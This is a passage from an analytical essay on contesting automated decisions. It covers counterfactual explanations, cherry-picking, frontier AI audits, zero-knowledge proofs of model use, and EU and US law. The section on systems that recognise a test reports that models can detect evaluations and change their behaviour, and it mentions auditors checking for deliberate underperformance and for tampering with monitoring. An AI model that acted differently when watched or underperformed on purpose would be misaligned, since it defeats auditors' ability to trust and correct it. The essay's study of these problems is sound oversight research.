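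The lender still gains if it counts one default as being as bad as nine missed good loans, which is the weighting that justifies a 90% threshold. On that scale, its losses fall from 162 to 132. So the theorem holds if we weight errors by their cost to the lender, but it doesn't guarantee fewer mistaken refusals for applicants.

It also assumes that the lender sees the extra facts about everyone. In an appeal, applicants choose what to send, and few will send evidence against themselves, so a reviewer has to consider what they might have left out.

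### Where counterfactuals help and where they don't

Counterfactuals work best in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. Huang and Grote start with discrimination. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. He needed the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the test. Without it, he could hardly claim that the test was why he didn't get the job.

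Even then he still needed evidence that his illness had lowered his score and that it didn't affect his work. Reports from earlier jobs helped with the second point. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual, but worse reports, might have had no case.

A counterfactual such as "you would have got an interview if you were white" may need no such support. It avoids the problem with nearby errors because it supports a different kind of claim. A loan applicant who wants to show that her ethnicity counted against her needs only facts about the model, which a counterfactual provides, whereas showing that the refusal was inaccurate takes facts about how often people like her repay.

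A counterfactual explanation can still miss discrimination. If a lender's model doesn't take ethnicity as an input, nobody can change that entry and rerun the model. The model might use postcode instead, which can reveal much the same thing in a segregated city. An applicant who showed that a different postcode would have changed the decision would still need more evidence to prove discrimination.

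Features can also matter in combination. A model might refuse a black woman and still refuse her if she were a white woman or a black man, but approve her if she were a white man. Checking each feature separately would miss this. With 10 suspect yes-or-no features, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations to try, and with 20 there are more than a million.

Huang and Grote conclude that the effort of providing all the relevant counterfactuals grows exponentially with the number of features. For 10 features, a typical lending model can score 1,023 altered applications very quickly, so computation is unlikely to be the main difficulty. It is harder to work out which results matter, and applicants would not want a letter listing all of them.

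The second kind of failure occurs when a generally reliable pattern doesn't fit a particular person, such as the vegan patient whose blood disorder gives him too much iron. The hospital can't easily select the most useful counterfactual for him because it would have to know where its model fails, and if it knew that, it would probably have fixed the model.

The third kind covers mistakes in data or computation. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual would expose the mistake if it gave the ratio she had to be below and she knew that hers was already lower. But the bank might send one about her savings instead. It would be much simpler to show her the recorded ratio and the figures behind it, and ask whether they are right.

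### Who chooses the counterfactual

Most software for generating counterfactuals is designed to show people how they could get a different decision, so developers often restrict it to factors that people can change. A lender using software restricted in this way could unintentionally withhold evidence of age discrimination.

A lender could also hide it on purpose. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking as reporting a counterfactual that isn't the best one by the provider's own criterion. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. Two of the changes that would have led to approval are:

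- earning €28,000 and being a man
- earning €26,000, having a permanent job and being 31.

If the lender prefers the fewest changes, it should report the first explanation. To avoid mentioning gender, it can report the second and say that it prefers the smallest overall distance between the real and the altered application. The second is closer by one reasonable measure of distance. The letter would not reveal that the lender chose its criterion after seeing the options.

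Even an auditor may not notice that a provider is leaving certain attributes out of its explanations. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed its explanations minimised the number of changes a person would need for a different decision, but that secretly avoided sex, marital status and relationship status. An auditor who checked the first 10 people would have found nothing wrong. Among the first 100, 8 people could have been given a better explanation.

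Chance variation makes selective explanations harder to detect. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other had to leave sensitive features alone. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, because the software stops at the first solution it finds. They recommend fixing the method, the criterion and the random settings in advance, because selective explanations are hard to catch afterwards.

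Fixed rules would stop a lender from changing its criterion, but an honest lender could still leave the applicant without the evidence she needs. One of Huang and Grote's examples involves Kenji, a rejected job applicant. Suppose the rule is to report the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, and for Kenji that is one more year of experience. It may also be true that the employer would have hired him if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to use the second counterfactual even though the change isn't the smallest.

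They therefore propose letting people query the model themselves, a limited number of times. Behm could have asked about his test score and then about his ethnicity, without waiting for the employer to choose. Stewart develops a similar idea, *counterfactual interrogation*, in more detail. A rejected person would have 30 days to request access and could submit up to 50 altered applications, which the organisation would have to run on the version of the model that made the decision.

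In Stewart's example, a hiring system scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to explain why the year should matter so much. The result gives her grounds for an appeal but doesn't automatically reverse the decision, because the employer might have a good answer.

Fifty questions are enough to test 10 suspect features one at a time, but not all 45 pairs as well. Allowing many more questions would make it easier for someone to reconstruct the model or extract private information from it. Organisations could also make the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers have done to cheat on emissions tests. Stewart suggests that regulators make unannounced checks.

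People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows his daily life well but not which part is relevant. They suggest providing case workers with legal and statistical knowledge, which would help but also make challenges much more expensive.

People can't detect some errors by querying the model, however many queries they make. Our applicant with the 85% score could learn exactly how the model responds to every change in her income and debts and still not know that people like her actually repay 94% of the time.

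### Enough for a review or enough for a reversal

Much of the apparent disagreement about explanations comes from different standards of evidence. Huang and Grote ask whether information is enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is enough to overturn the decision. In the loan case, the evidence might compare like this:

| What the applicant can show | Enough for a review? | Enough for a reversal? |
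|---|---|---|
| The model would approve a nearly identical application | Perhaps, but every threshold produces such pairs | No |
| The model would approve her if only her ethnicity were different | Yes | Usually, if the law or the lender's own rules forbid using ethnicity |
| 7 of 20 equally good models would approve her | Yes | Not by itself, since 13 would refuse her |
| The model approves her once the lender corrects her income | Yes | Yes |
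| She has paid her rent on time for years | Yes | Only if the reviewer concludes that she meets the threshold |

Explanations do better by the lower standard than the theorems suggest, because a strange counterfactual can be a sign of a bad model. The German model that rated a slightly larger loan more favourably was correct for only 68% of test applicants, whereas approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. The applicant's explanation didn't prove that her refusal was wrong, but she was right to suspect the model.

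Defenders of explanations can also point out that what-if access provides counterfactuals. When an applicant corrects her income and asks what the model would decide, the answer is a counterfactual explanation that she chose. Freiesleben and colleagues have a good case against relying on whatever explanation the lender sends, but their case against counterfactuals in general is weaker because their own argument about wrong data depends on them.

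But if any sign of a nearby error triggered a review, as the lower standard would allow, nearly all of our lender's 30,000 refused applicants could demand one. Reviewers would have to limit the attention they gave each case, and an odd explanation would no longer help much to distinguish one case from another.

Stewart's legal cases provide a little evidence on whether explanations help in practice. Among challengers who had access to evidence, the win rate was 94% both when the organisation had explained its decision in detail and when it had given no explanation. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Four cases are far too few to establish much, and the selection problems in this collection affect all the figures. Still, the results fit the view that an explanation is most useful when it leads someone to evidence.

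Another response is to avoid after-the-fact explanations. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, prefer models that people can read from the start, while accepting that these are sometimes less accurate. They aren't always less accurate. In the German example, a decision tree with at most three questions correctly classified about 73% of test applicants, five percentage points more than the much deeper tree. An applicant could follow the short tree to her own refusal and see every fact it used. She still couldn't tell from the tree whether its rule was a good one, the difficulty Selbst and Barocas identified.

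### Grading the methods

Explanations can also fail because the software describes the model badly. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose grading interpretation methods before anyone relies on them. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers:

1. The model predicts well, and the method describes it faithfully and usefully for a particular task.
2. Independent experts can check the method's output, ideally without knowing which results are real and which are controls.
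3. The output stays stable when the input barely changes, and different groups understand it in the same way.
4. The method works across many datasets and settings.
5. People act on its findings, and new experiments or field trials confirm them.

Some of these tests would help with the problems above. The third tier should identify software that gives an applicant a different explanation each time it runs. The first tier requires a method to be useful to its intended users, and Sanchez and Yu say that a description unconnected to the relevant norms is useless for contesting a decision.

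The paper's best grades go to iterative random forests, a method for finding combinations of features that matter together. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations the method had suggested. This is impressive evidence for a method of scientific discovery, but Yu helped develop all four methods the paper grades. The paper's examples come from biology, medicine, neuroscience and language models, and none involves a person challenging a decision.

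A high grade also wouldn't solve the problem of nearby errors. In the example with x, the counterfactual and the LIME formula both described the model perfectly, but neither showed that a decision about the person was wrong. A suitable fifth-tier test for lending would approve a random sample of refused applicants whose explanations looked suspicious and a random sample of other refused applicants with similar scores. If the first group repaid much more often, suspicious explanations would be useful evidence of mistaken refusals.

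## Whether expert verification can replace individual challenge

Some applicants who are wrongly refused can't tell that the decision was a mistake. The model gives our applicant an 85% chance of repaying, although people like her repay 94% of the time. She can't find this error in her file or by querying the model, but an expert with enough data might. Perhaps experts should therefore do all the checking, and applicants would lose little by having no right to challenge decisions.

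### The case for leaving it to experts

Testing a lending model requires thousands of past cases, access to the model and some knowledge of statistics, while an applicant usually has only their own case. An auditor could obtain repayment records from other lenders and notice that a group repays more often than the model predicts. If the lender then corrected the model, everyone in the group would benefit, including people who would never have appealed.

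Auditors can also examine things that a lender has good reason not to publish, such as other customers' files. Brundage and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on auditing, make this argument about developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. They think public transparency alone can't give outsiders well-founded confidence, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and prospective buyers under controlled terms.

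*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) compares AI to medicine. People have safely taken acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because clinical testing showed that it works, although scientists don't fully understand how. Patients rely on doctors and pharmacists they trust instead of checking the pharmacology themselves. The paper proposes a similar "reliance-trust chain" for AI, in which laypeople rely on outputs that trusted experts have verified.

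These are good reasons to have audits. Whether audits can also replace appeals depends on what auditors can find out about individual decisions.

### What a frontier AI audit would check

The idea of auditing AI developers is not new. The 2020 report on verifiable claims recommended a task force to work out how to conduct and fund third-party audits. The 2026 paper describes in much more detail what auditors would do. They would check claims and practices relating to four kinds of risk:

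- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a system permanently deleting important files
- theft of models or user data
- social harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a finding can be true of one system and still mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve the public version of a model while staff use a riskier version internally. A company might also relax a filter or give the model a new tool soon after the audit.

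How much auditors can rule out depends on what they see, so the paper proposes four levels of assurance.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of test logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
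| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits.

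Financial conflicts of interest are one obstacle to expert verification. Auditors who depend on a few large clients have a reason to be lenient with them, and the paper cites the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings. Many of the people qualified to audit AI companies also own shares in them. Detailed criteria for passing an audit don't exist yet. At the higher levels, auditors also have to establish that nobody has left anything out, which is hard when an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

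SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to check against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will apparently hire its own auditor, and Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries.

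These audits concern companies and their models. If our lender built its system on a frontier model, even a level 4 audit of the developer wouldn't show whether the lender had judged our applicant correctly. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers' audits need to be combined with assessments of how others use the models.

### Proving a decision without revealing the model

A more basic problem for an auditor is that the lender could show them one model and use another on applicants. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to prevent this. They wanted an organisation to be able to prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that it applied the same rules to everyone and fixed them before seeing who applied, without having to reveal the rules.

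The method combines two tools. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope: it hides what is inside, but whoever sealed it can't change the contents later. A *zero-knowledge proof*, as *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) explains, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lender could use them as follows:

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a commitment c = Com(M, r), a short string that it computes from its model M and some secret random numbers r.
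2. The lender runs the model on an applicant's data x and sends her the decision y.
3. It also sends a proof that it knows an M and an r for which c = Com(M, r) and y = M(x).
4. Her software checks the proof using only c, x and y.

To check a calculation without seeing it, many of these systems turn the model's arithmetic into polynomials and test them at points that the lender can't predict. If the lender faked a step, its polynomial would differ from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than 10 points, so a check at a point chosen at random from 2⁶¹ possibilities would miss the fake with a probability of at most 10/2⁶¹, or about 4 in a billion billion. Commitments stop the lender from changing its polynomials once it knows the point, and random masking keeps the model secret.

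A valid proof rules out a swapped model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes the same protection for a related proof of how well a secret language model performs on public data. Except with negligible probability, a dishonest developer can't substitute another model, change its declared design or claim a score the model doesn't reach.

The proof leaves three important questions open:

- *Is the data true?* If the lender recorded our applicant's income as $6,000 too low, it can still prove that the model refused her on that figure. But she needs x to check the proof, so the lender has to show her the data, and she may notice the mistake. She would lose this benefit if the lender used a version of the proof that kept some inputs secret.
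- *Is the model fair?* The committed model might use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. The proof would show only that everyone faced the same unfair rule.
- *Is the decision right?* The lender can prove that its model scored her at 85%, but the proof has no bearing on whether people like her repay 94% of the time.

Newer systems can prove additional claims, but each proof leaves some questions open. *FairZK* (2025) can prove that a secret model meets a particular measure of fairness, and took 343 seconds to do so for a model with 47 million parameters. It calculates the measure from the model and summary information about its inputs, without using results for a specific group of people. Somebody still has to decide whether that measure is the right one for lending.

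*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for a company to prove that it trained its model correctly on a dataset it had committed to. The method works for XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables, and the tests included data on credit-card-style defaults. A lender could use the proof to show that nobody had altered the model by hand. But the proof would still be valid if the loan records were wrong or unrepresentative.

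Melissaris and colleagues also found that earlier systems had gaps that let companies cheat. One trick exploits the way the arithmetic wraps round after a maximum value, like a car's odometer. People who rely on a cryptographic proof therefore still depend on experts having checked the proof system.

*ExpProof* (2025) applies the approach to LIME explanations, which estimate how each feature affected a score. It lets a company prove that it computed an explanation correctly from its secret model, which would stop a lender from inventing one. But even a correctly computed explanation only describes the model, so it can't show by itself that the model misjudges people like our applicant.

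The time needed to generate a proof is a serious problem for large models. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) timed an existing system on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a 192-core machine, generating a response took 94.55 milliseconds and generating a proof for 64 tokens (pieces of text) took 147.7 seconds, roughly 1,560 times as long. Their method splits the proof into linked parts that the machine can work on simultaneously, which made generating the proof up to 6.84 times faster.

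Such delays would make a chatbot unusable, but a lender could probably tolerate them. At 147.7 seconds each, proofs for 100,000 loan decisions a year would occupy one such machine for 171 days, and a typical lending model is far smaller than GPT-2.

These proofs might be most useful to people who already have a right to query the model. If every answer came with a proof tied to the published commitment, the applicant would know that she was querying the model used to refuse her application, not the test version that behaves better, which Stewart worries about. Verification would then strengthen an individual challenge without replacing it.

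### What an audit can't tell the applicant

Suppose an auditor picks 400 of the lender's 100,000 decisions at random, checks them against applicants' documents and the lender's rules, and finds 20 errors. That is an error rate of 5%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

So between about 2,900 and 7,100 of the 100,000 decisions are probably wrong. A regulator could use this range to decide whether the lender needs to change its procedures. But apart from the 20 errors in the sample, nobody knows which decisions are wrong, so an applicant outside the sample learns only that the lender makes mistakes.

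A larger audit gives a more precise estimate but does not help many more people. With 1,600 decisions and the same error rate, the range would narrow to between 3,900 and 6,100 mistaken decisions. The auditor would find about 80 of them, leaving around 98% unidentified.

The overall figure also mixes mistaken approvals with mistaken refusals. Only about 120 of the 400 sampled decisions would be refusals. If 12 of those were wrong, the estimated number of mistaken refusals among all 30,000 would range from about 1,400 to 4,600. An auditor who cares mainly about refused applicants should draw a separate, larger sample of refusals.

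Even then, checking files won't reveal every kind of error. Our applicant's documents match her file and the lender followed its own procedure, so an auditor who sampled her case would probably mark it correct. Finding the error in her case requires repayment data on many similar people.

### What appeals can't tell the auditor

Suppose that 600 of the 30,000 refused applicants appeal and 240 win. Even if the reviewers judged every appeal correctly, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 240 to 29,640, because nobody has reviewed the other 29,400. The 40% success rate can't be extended to all refusals because the applicants who appealed aren't a random sample.

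Two quite different lenders could produce the same appeal figures:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,200 (4%) | 15,000 (50%) |
| Wrongly refused applicants who appeal | 20%, or 240 | 1.6%, or 240 |
| Correctly refused applicants who appeal | 1.25%, or 360 | 2.4%, or 360 |
| Appeals that succeed | 240 of 600 | 240 of 600 |

At Lender A, applicants can tell fairly well whether they were wronged. At Lender B, wrongly refused applicants are less likely to appeal than rightly refused ones, perhaps because the errors are hard to see. The same caution applies to the high success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals.

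A random audit can show which situation is closer to the truth. If the audit suggests that about 3,000 refusals are wrong, the 240 successful appeals corrected 8% of them. Across the range of 1,400 to 4,600, the share would be between 5% and 17%. Most wrongly refused applicants would have got nothing from the appeals process, but the audit alone would have identified only 12 of them.

### Using appeals to direct an audit

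Appeals can be a good way to find errors, even though they are a poor way to estimate an error rate. Suppose seasonal workers made up only 5% of the refused applicants (1,500 of 30,000) but 38% of the successful appeals (90 of 240). An auditor might then check a random sample of 200 of these workers' refusals and find that 60 were wrong. This would suggest that around 450 of the 1,500 were wrong, and the lender could reasonably recheck all 1,500, including those of people who never appealed.

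The original audit would almost certainly have missed this pattern of errors among refused seasonal workers, because a random sample of 400 decisions would contain only about six of them, and two errors in six cases wouldn't look like a pattern.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for frontier AI. They want auditors to combine periodic assessments with continuous monitoring, carry out extra reviews after events such as serious incidents, and be free to widen their inquiry when problems emerge. A cluster of successful appeals could trigger an extra review at a lender.

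An advice centre may have helped seasonal workers to appeal, which would produce the cluster even if the lender treated them no worse than anyone else. The auditor therefore needs a random sample of seasonal workers before drawing conclusions. The auditor also needs one of everyone else, because an audit that only followed appeals would overlook groups who rarely complain.

### Systems that recognise a test

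Audits work best when a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the most capable AI systems don't meet this condition. Rost compares six ways of overseeing technology and finds a different obstacle in each.

| What stops overseers from seeing | Example | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | COMPAS, the program that scores defendants | Yes |
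| Too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised in the US | Partly |
| Standards bodies turn legal ideas such as fairness into technical rules | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Nothing physical to measure | Nuclear inspections as a model for AI | No |
| The system detects tests and adapts | Safety tests of frontier models by a UK government institute | No |
| The company designs, runs and interprets its own checks | AI companies' voluntary commitments | No |

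COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that anyone with statistical training could assess if the company disclosed how it works. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but an evaluator of an AI system can only show that it has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one. Rost cites evidence that recent models can tell when they are being evaluated, with nearly 80% accuracy, and adjust their behavior. An evaluator with full access to a model and its training records might still be unable to predict how it will behave in use.

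A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is at least as much a problem for experts as for the public. An auditor's certificate for such a model could be worse than no certificate, because people would stop looking for problems.

But Rost probably goes too far in saying that disclosure doesn't help. An auditor's copy is the same model and responds differently only to inputs that look like a test, so the auditor can replay real inputs from ordinary use and look for differences. Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors at level 2 and above to use a model's internals to investigate whether it is deliberately underperforming. Both methods may fail against a very capable system, but both depend on disclosure.

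Complaints about real decisions become more valuable when tests are unreliable, because they come from outside the test. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, she has evidence of how it behaves in use, even if it passed every evaluation. Our lender's model is much simpler. It receives an income, some debts and a payment history, and cannot detect an audit unless someone builds in a way to do so.

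Rost's broader pattern, in which oversight gets worse as systems become more capable, is less secure. He rated each form of oversight on six requirements, including accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Leaving out the nuclear analogy, he rated three requirements as under strain or failing for sentencing tools, one for medical devices, three for the AI Act, four for the UK institute and six for the voluntary commitments. Without the voluntary commitments, there is little sign of the pattern. Rost made all the ratings alone, and acknowledges that the oversight of the most capable systems may be weak simply because companies and governments designed it badly.

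The six American companies have promised to hire auditors. If those auditors are independent, they would begin to fix the last problem in the table, because someone outside each company would be checking the company.

### Verification in place of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues want expert verification to replace the explanations that software produces after a decision. They focus on complex models, and their main logical argument is about *proxy models*, simpler models that imitate the original to explain it. They argue that if the proxy matches the original completely, the original was already understandable and needed no proxy. If it doesn't match, someone needs a third model to explain the difference, and so on without end.

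This shows that a proxy can't be both complete and simpler than the thing it explains, but an explanation can be useful without being complete. People can find the station with a street map that leaves out nearly everything else about the city. Many explanations also don't need a proxy. The lender can run the actual model once with $5,000 added to our applicant's income to establish that it would have approved them.

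The empirical evidence is stronger. In one cited study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI system with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians notice the bias. The result is a good reason not to treat explanations as a safeguard against a bad model, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the harm, since a biased system would probably mislead people without them.

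Afroogh and colleagues also consider having experts check the explanations as a compromise. They reject it because an expert who endorses an inaccurate explanation only produces "expert-endorsed misinformation". This objection is fair when the explanation is a proxy that nobody can compare with the original model, but it is much weaker when the expert can run the model and see whether the explanation is true.

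The larger difficulty is that they evaluate explanations mainly by whether users' trust ends up well placed. They mention contesting incorrect decisions as another purpose, but their medical analogy doesn't remove the need to contest them. A patient who relies on a tested drug can still report a bad reaction and ask for a different prescription. Regulators also depend on such reports. Rost gives American medical devices some of his highest ratings for oversight, which includes both expert review before sale and a public database of harmful incidents. Later recalls suggest that expert review doesn't catch every problem in advance.

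Their proposal also uses "verification" for two different tasks. Experts can certify that a system performs well overall, or check individual outputs before anyone acts on them. Certification helps our applicant no more than the audit did. Checking every output comes much closer to replacing appeals, and a lender might be able to afford it. At ten minutes each, 30,000 refusals would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time reviewers for a year.

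Those reviewers would catch some mistakes that applicants never notice. But they would work from the lender's file, which lacks some of the best evidence. A reviewer can't consider years of rent receipts without knowing they exist. Similarly, the hospital's experts could approve the prediction about the vegan patient as medically sensible if his records didn't mention his blood disorder.

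## How current laws divide or merge the three

A refused applicant's rights depend largely on where she lives. Most duties in the main laws on automated decisions serve one of trust, verification and contestability more than the other two, though the laws don't use these terms as headings.

| Law | Notice to the public (trust) | Documentation for authorities (verification) | Information for the person affected (contestability) | Human review (contestability) |
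|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, since 2018 | Notice when a company collects data | Records and impact assessments; regulators can audit | Which data the company used and how, on request | Yes, for most decisions a machine makes alone |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Public register of high-risk systems | Technical documentation and logs | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to one |
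| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Prominent notice before use | Records kept for three years | A description within 30 days; access to data and correction | Yes, within limits |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Notice before use | Risk assessments | The system's purpose and output, and how the business used it, on request | Yes, unless the business offers an opt-out instead |
| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | An entry in the privacy policy | None under the new duty | Nothing about the particular decision | No |

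Notice fits only loosely under trust, because learning that a lender uses a model gives a borrower little reason to trust or distrust the model. But she can't ask about a model she doesn't know about, so notice also supports contestability.

### One phrase for two purposes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with automated decisions in four articles. Articles 13 and 14 list what a company must tell people when it gets their data, whether from them or from someone else. Article 15 lists what people can get on request, including after a decision. Where a machine makes a significant decision alone, all three require the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences.

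Article 22 bans such decisions, with exceptions for those necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender would usually rely on the contract exception. It must then let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The article sets no standard for the review and doesn't specify when the lender must reverse a refusal.

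The shared phrase caused trouble because the three articles apply at different times. When our applicant fills in the form, there is no decision to explain yet, so the lender can only describe how its model works in general. A month later, she wants to know why the lender refused her. A lender could argue that the same words entitled her only to the same general description, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether she could get more.

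### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with that question in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, CK's credit score was good.

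CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give CK either meaningful information about the logic involved or an adequate reason for withholding it. The ruling was final, but the Vienna court responsible for enforcing it didn't know exactly what the company had to disclose. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice in February 2022 and received an answer on 27 February 2025.

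According to the press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, but it didn't require one in every case.

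Dun & Bradstreet could also invoke trade secrets. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies the provision at issue as section 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act, under which people generally had no right of access where it would endanger a company's secrets. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a general exclusion. A company that considers information secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

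This procedure connects verification to an individual challenge, because somebody independent reads the confidential material when one customer asks about her own case.

The word "actually" also matters because a company could send a clear description of a procedure it never followed. A customer who was refused despite a good score has reason to suspect something like this. She can't compare the description with the model, but a regulator or judge can. The list of topics in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) includes "Verification of the accuracy of the information provided".

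### Whether the information would have been enough

With a proper description of the procedure, CK could have looked for two of the three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision. She might have found somebody else's debt in the data the company used, or noticed what was missing and sent in, for example, five years of paid phone bills. She could not have found the third kind, disagreement among equally good models, because a description of one procedure doesn't show what other models would have decided.

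It wouldn't have exposed a badly estimated probability either, like our applicant's 85%. Dun & Bradstreet could have described its procedure honestly and completely without anyone noticing such an error.

CK also had to deal with two companies, the credit agency and the phone operator. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a business draws strongly on it. That sensibly puts the duty to explain on the agency, which knows how it calculated the score. But only the operator can offer a phone contract, and a corrected score probably wouldn't oblige it to do so.

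The Court of Justice also took about three years to answer the Vienna court's question, so a two-year contract signed on the day the question was sent would have expired a year before the answer arrived. The answer didn't end the dispute, because the Court of Justice only interprets EU law and the national court decides the case. Later applicants probably gained more than CK. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian regulator wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to explain what information people can now request about credit scoring (Datenschutzbehörde (2025)).

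### The fine for Uber

Press reports in August 2026 put a Dutch fine on Uber at €825 million. The French data protection authority, CNIL, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, gives the exact amount as €824,990,000 in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026). Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You* quotes the same figure from the Dutch authority.

Uber had blocked the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and drivers with low customer ratings, and it blocked some of the low-rated drivers permanently. The Dutch authority classed these as automated decisions because no human took part in them, and they significantly affected drivers, who can't earn without an account. The authority also faulted Uber for not adequately informing drivers, according to Sterling's Reuters report based on the decision, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.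 The CNIL's statement links a failure to inform drivers only to an earlier fine of €10 million, in 2023. Uber replied that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal.

The €825 million fine is large even by GDPR standards. The regulation caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion for 2025, so the cap was about €1.78 billion and the fine was 46% of it.

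A blocked driver could hardly have found out on his own whether a human had looked at his case, since that depends on Uber's internal procedures. Regulators with investigative powers could, and did after a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. So the drivers' right to contest decisions depended on verification by someone else. The process was also slow, as the complaint dates from 2020. The fine goes to the state, and paying it doesn't reopen anybody's account.

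### Reasons without a review in the EU AI Act

The AI Act separates its audiences more clearly than the GDPR does. For systems it classes as high-risk, including most that assess people's creditworthiness, the main duties run as follows:

- The developer writes technical documentation for the authorities, covering matters such as the system's design, training data and test results.
- The developer gives *deployers*, meaning organisations that use the system, instructions that cover its accuracy, its known limits and how staff should oversee it.
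- The deployer tells people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.
- Under Article 86, a person whom a decision significantly harms can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Few of these duties help our applicant yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it may formally apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk appear to be among the postponed provisions, so a lender could reasonably argue that applicants can't rely on Article 86 yet. For now, an applicant in the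 EU relies mainly on the GDPR.

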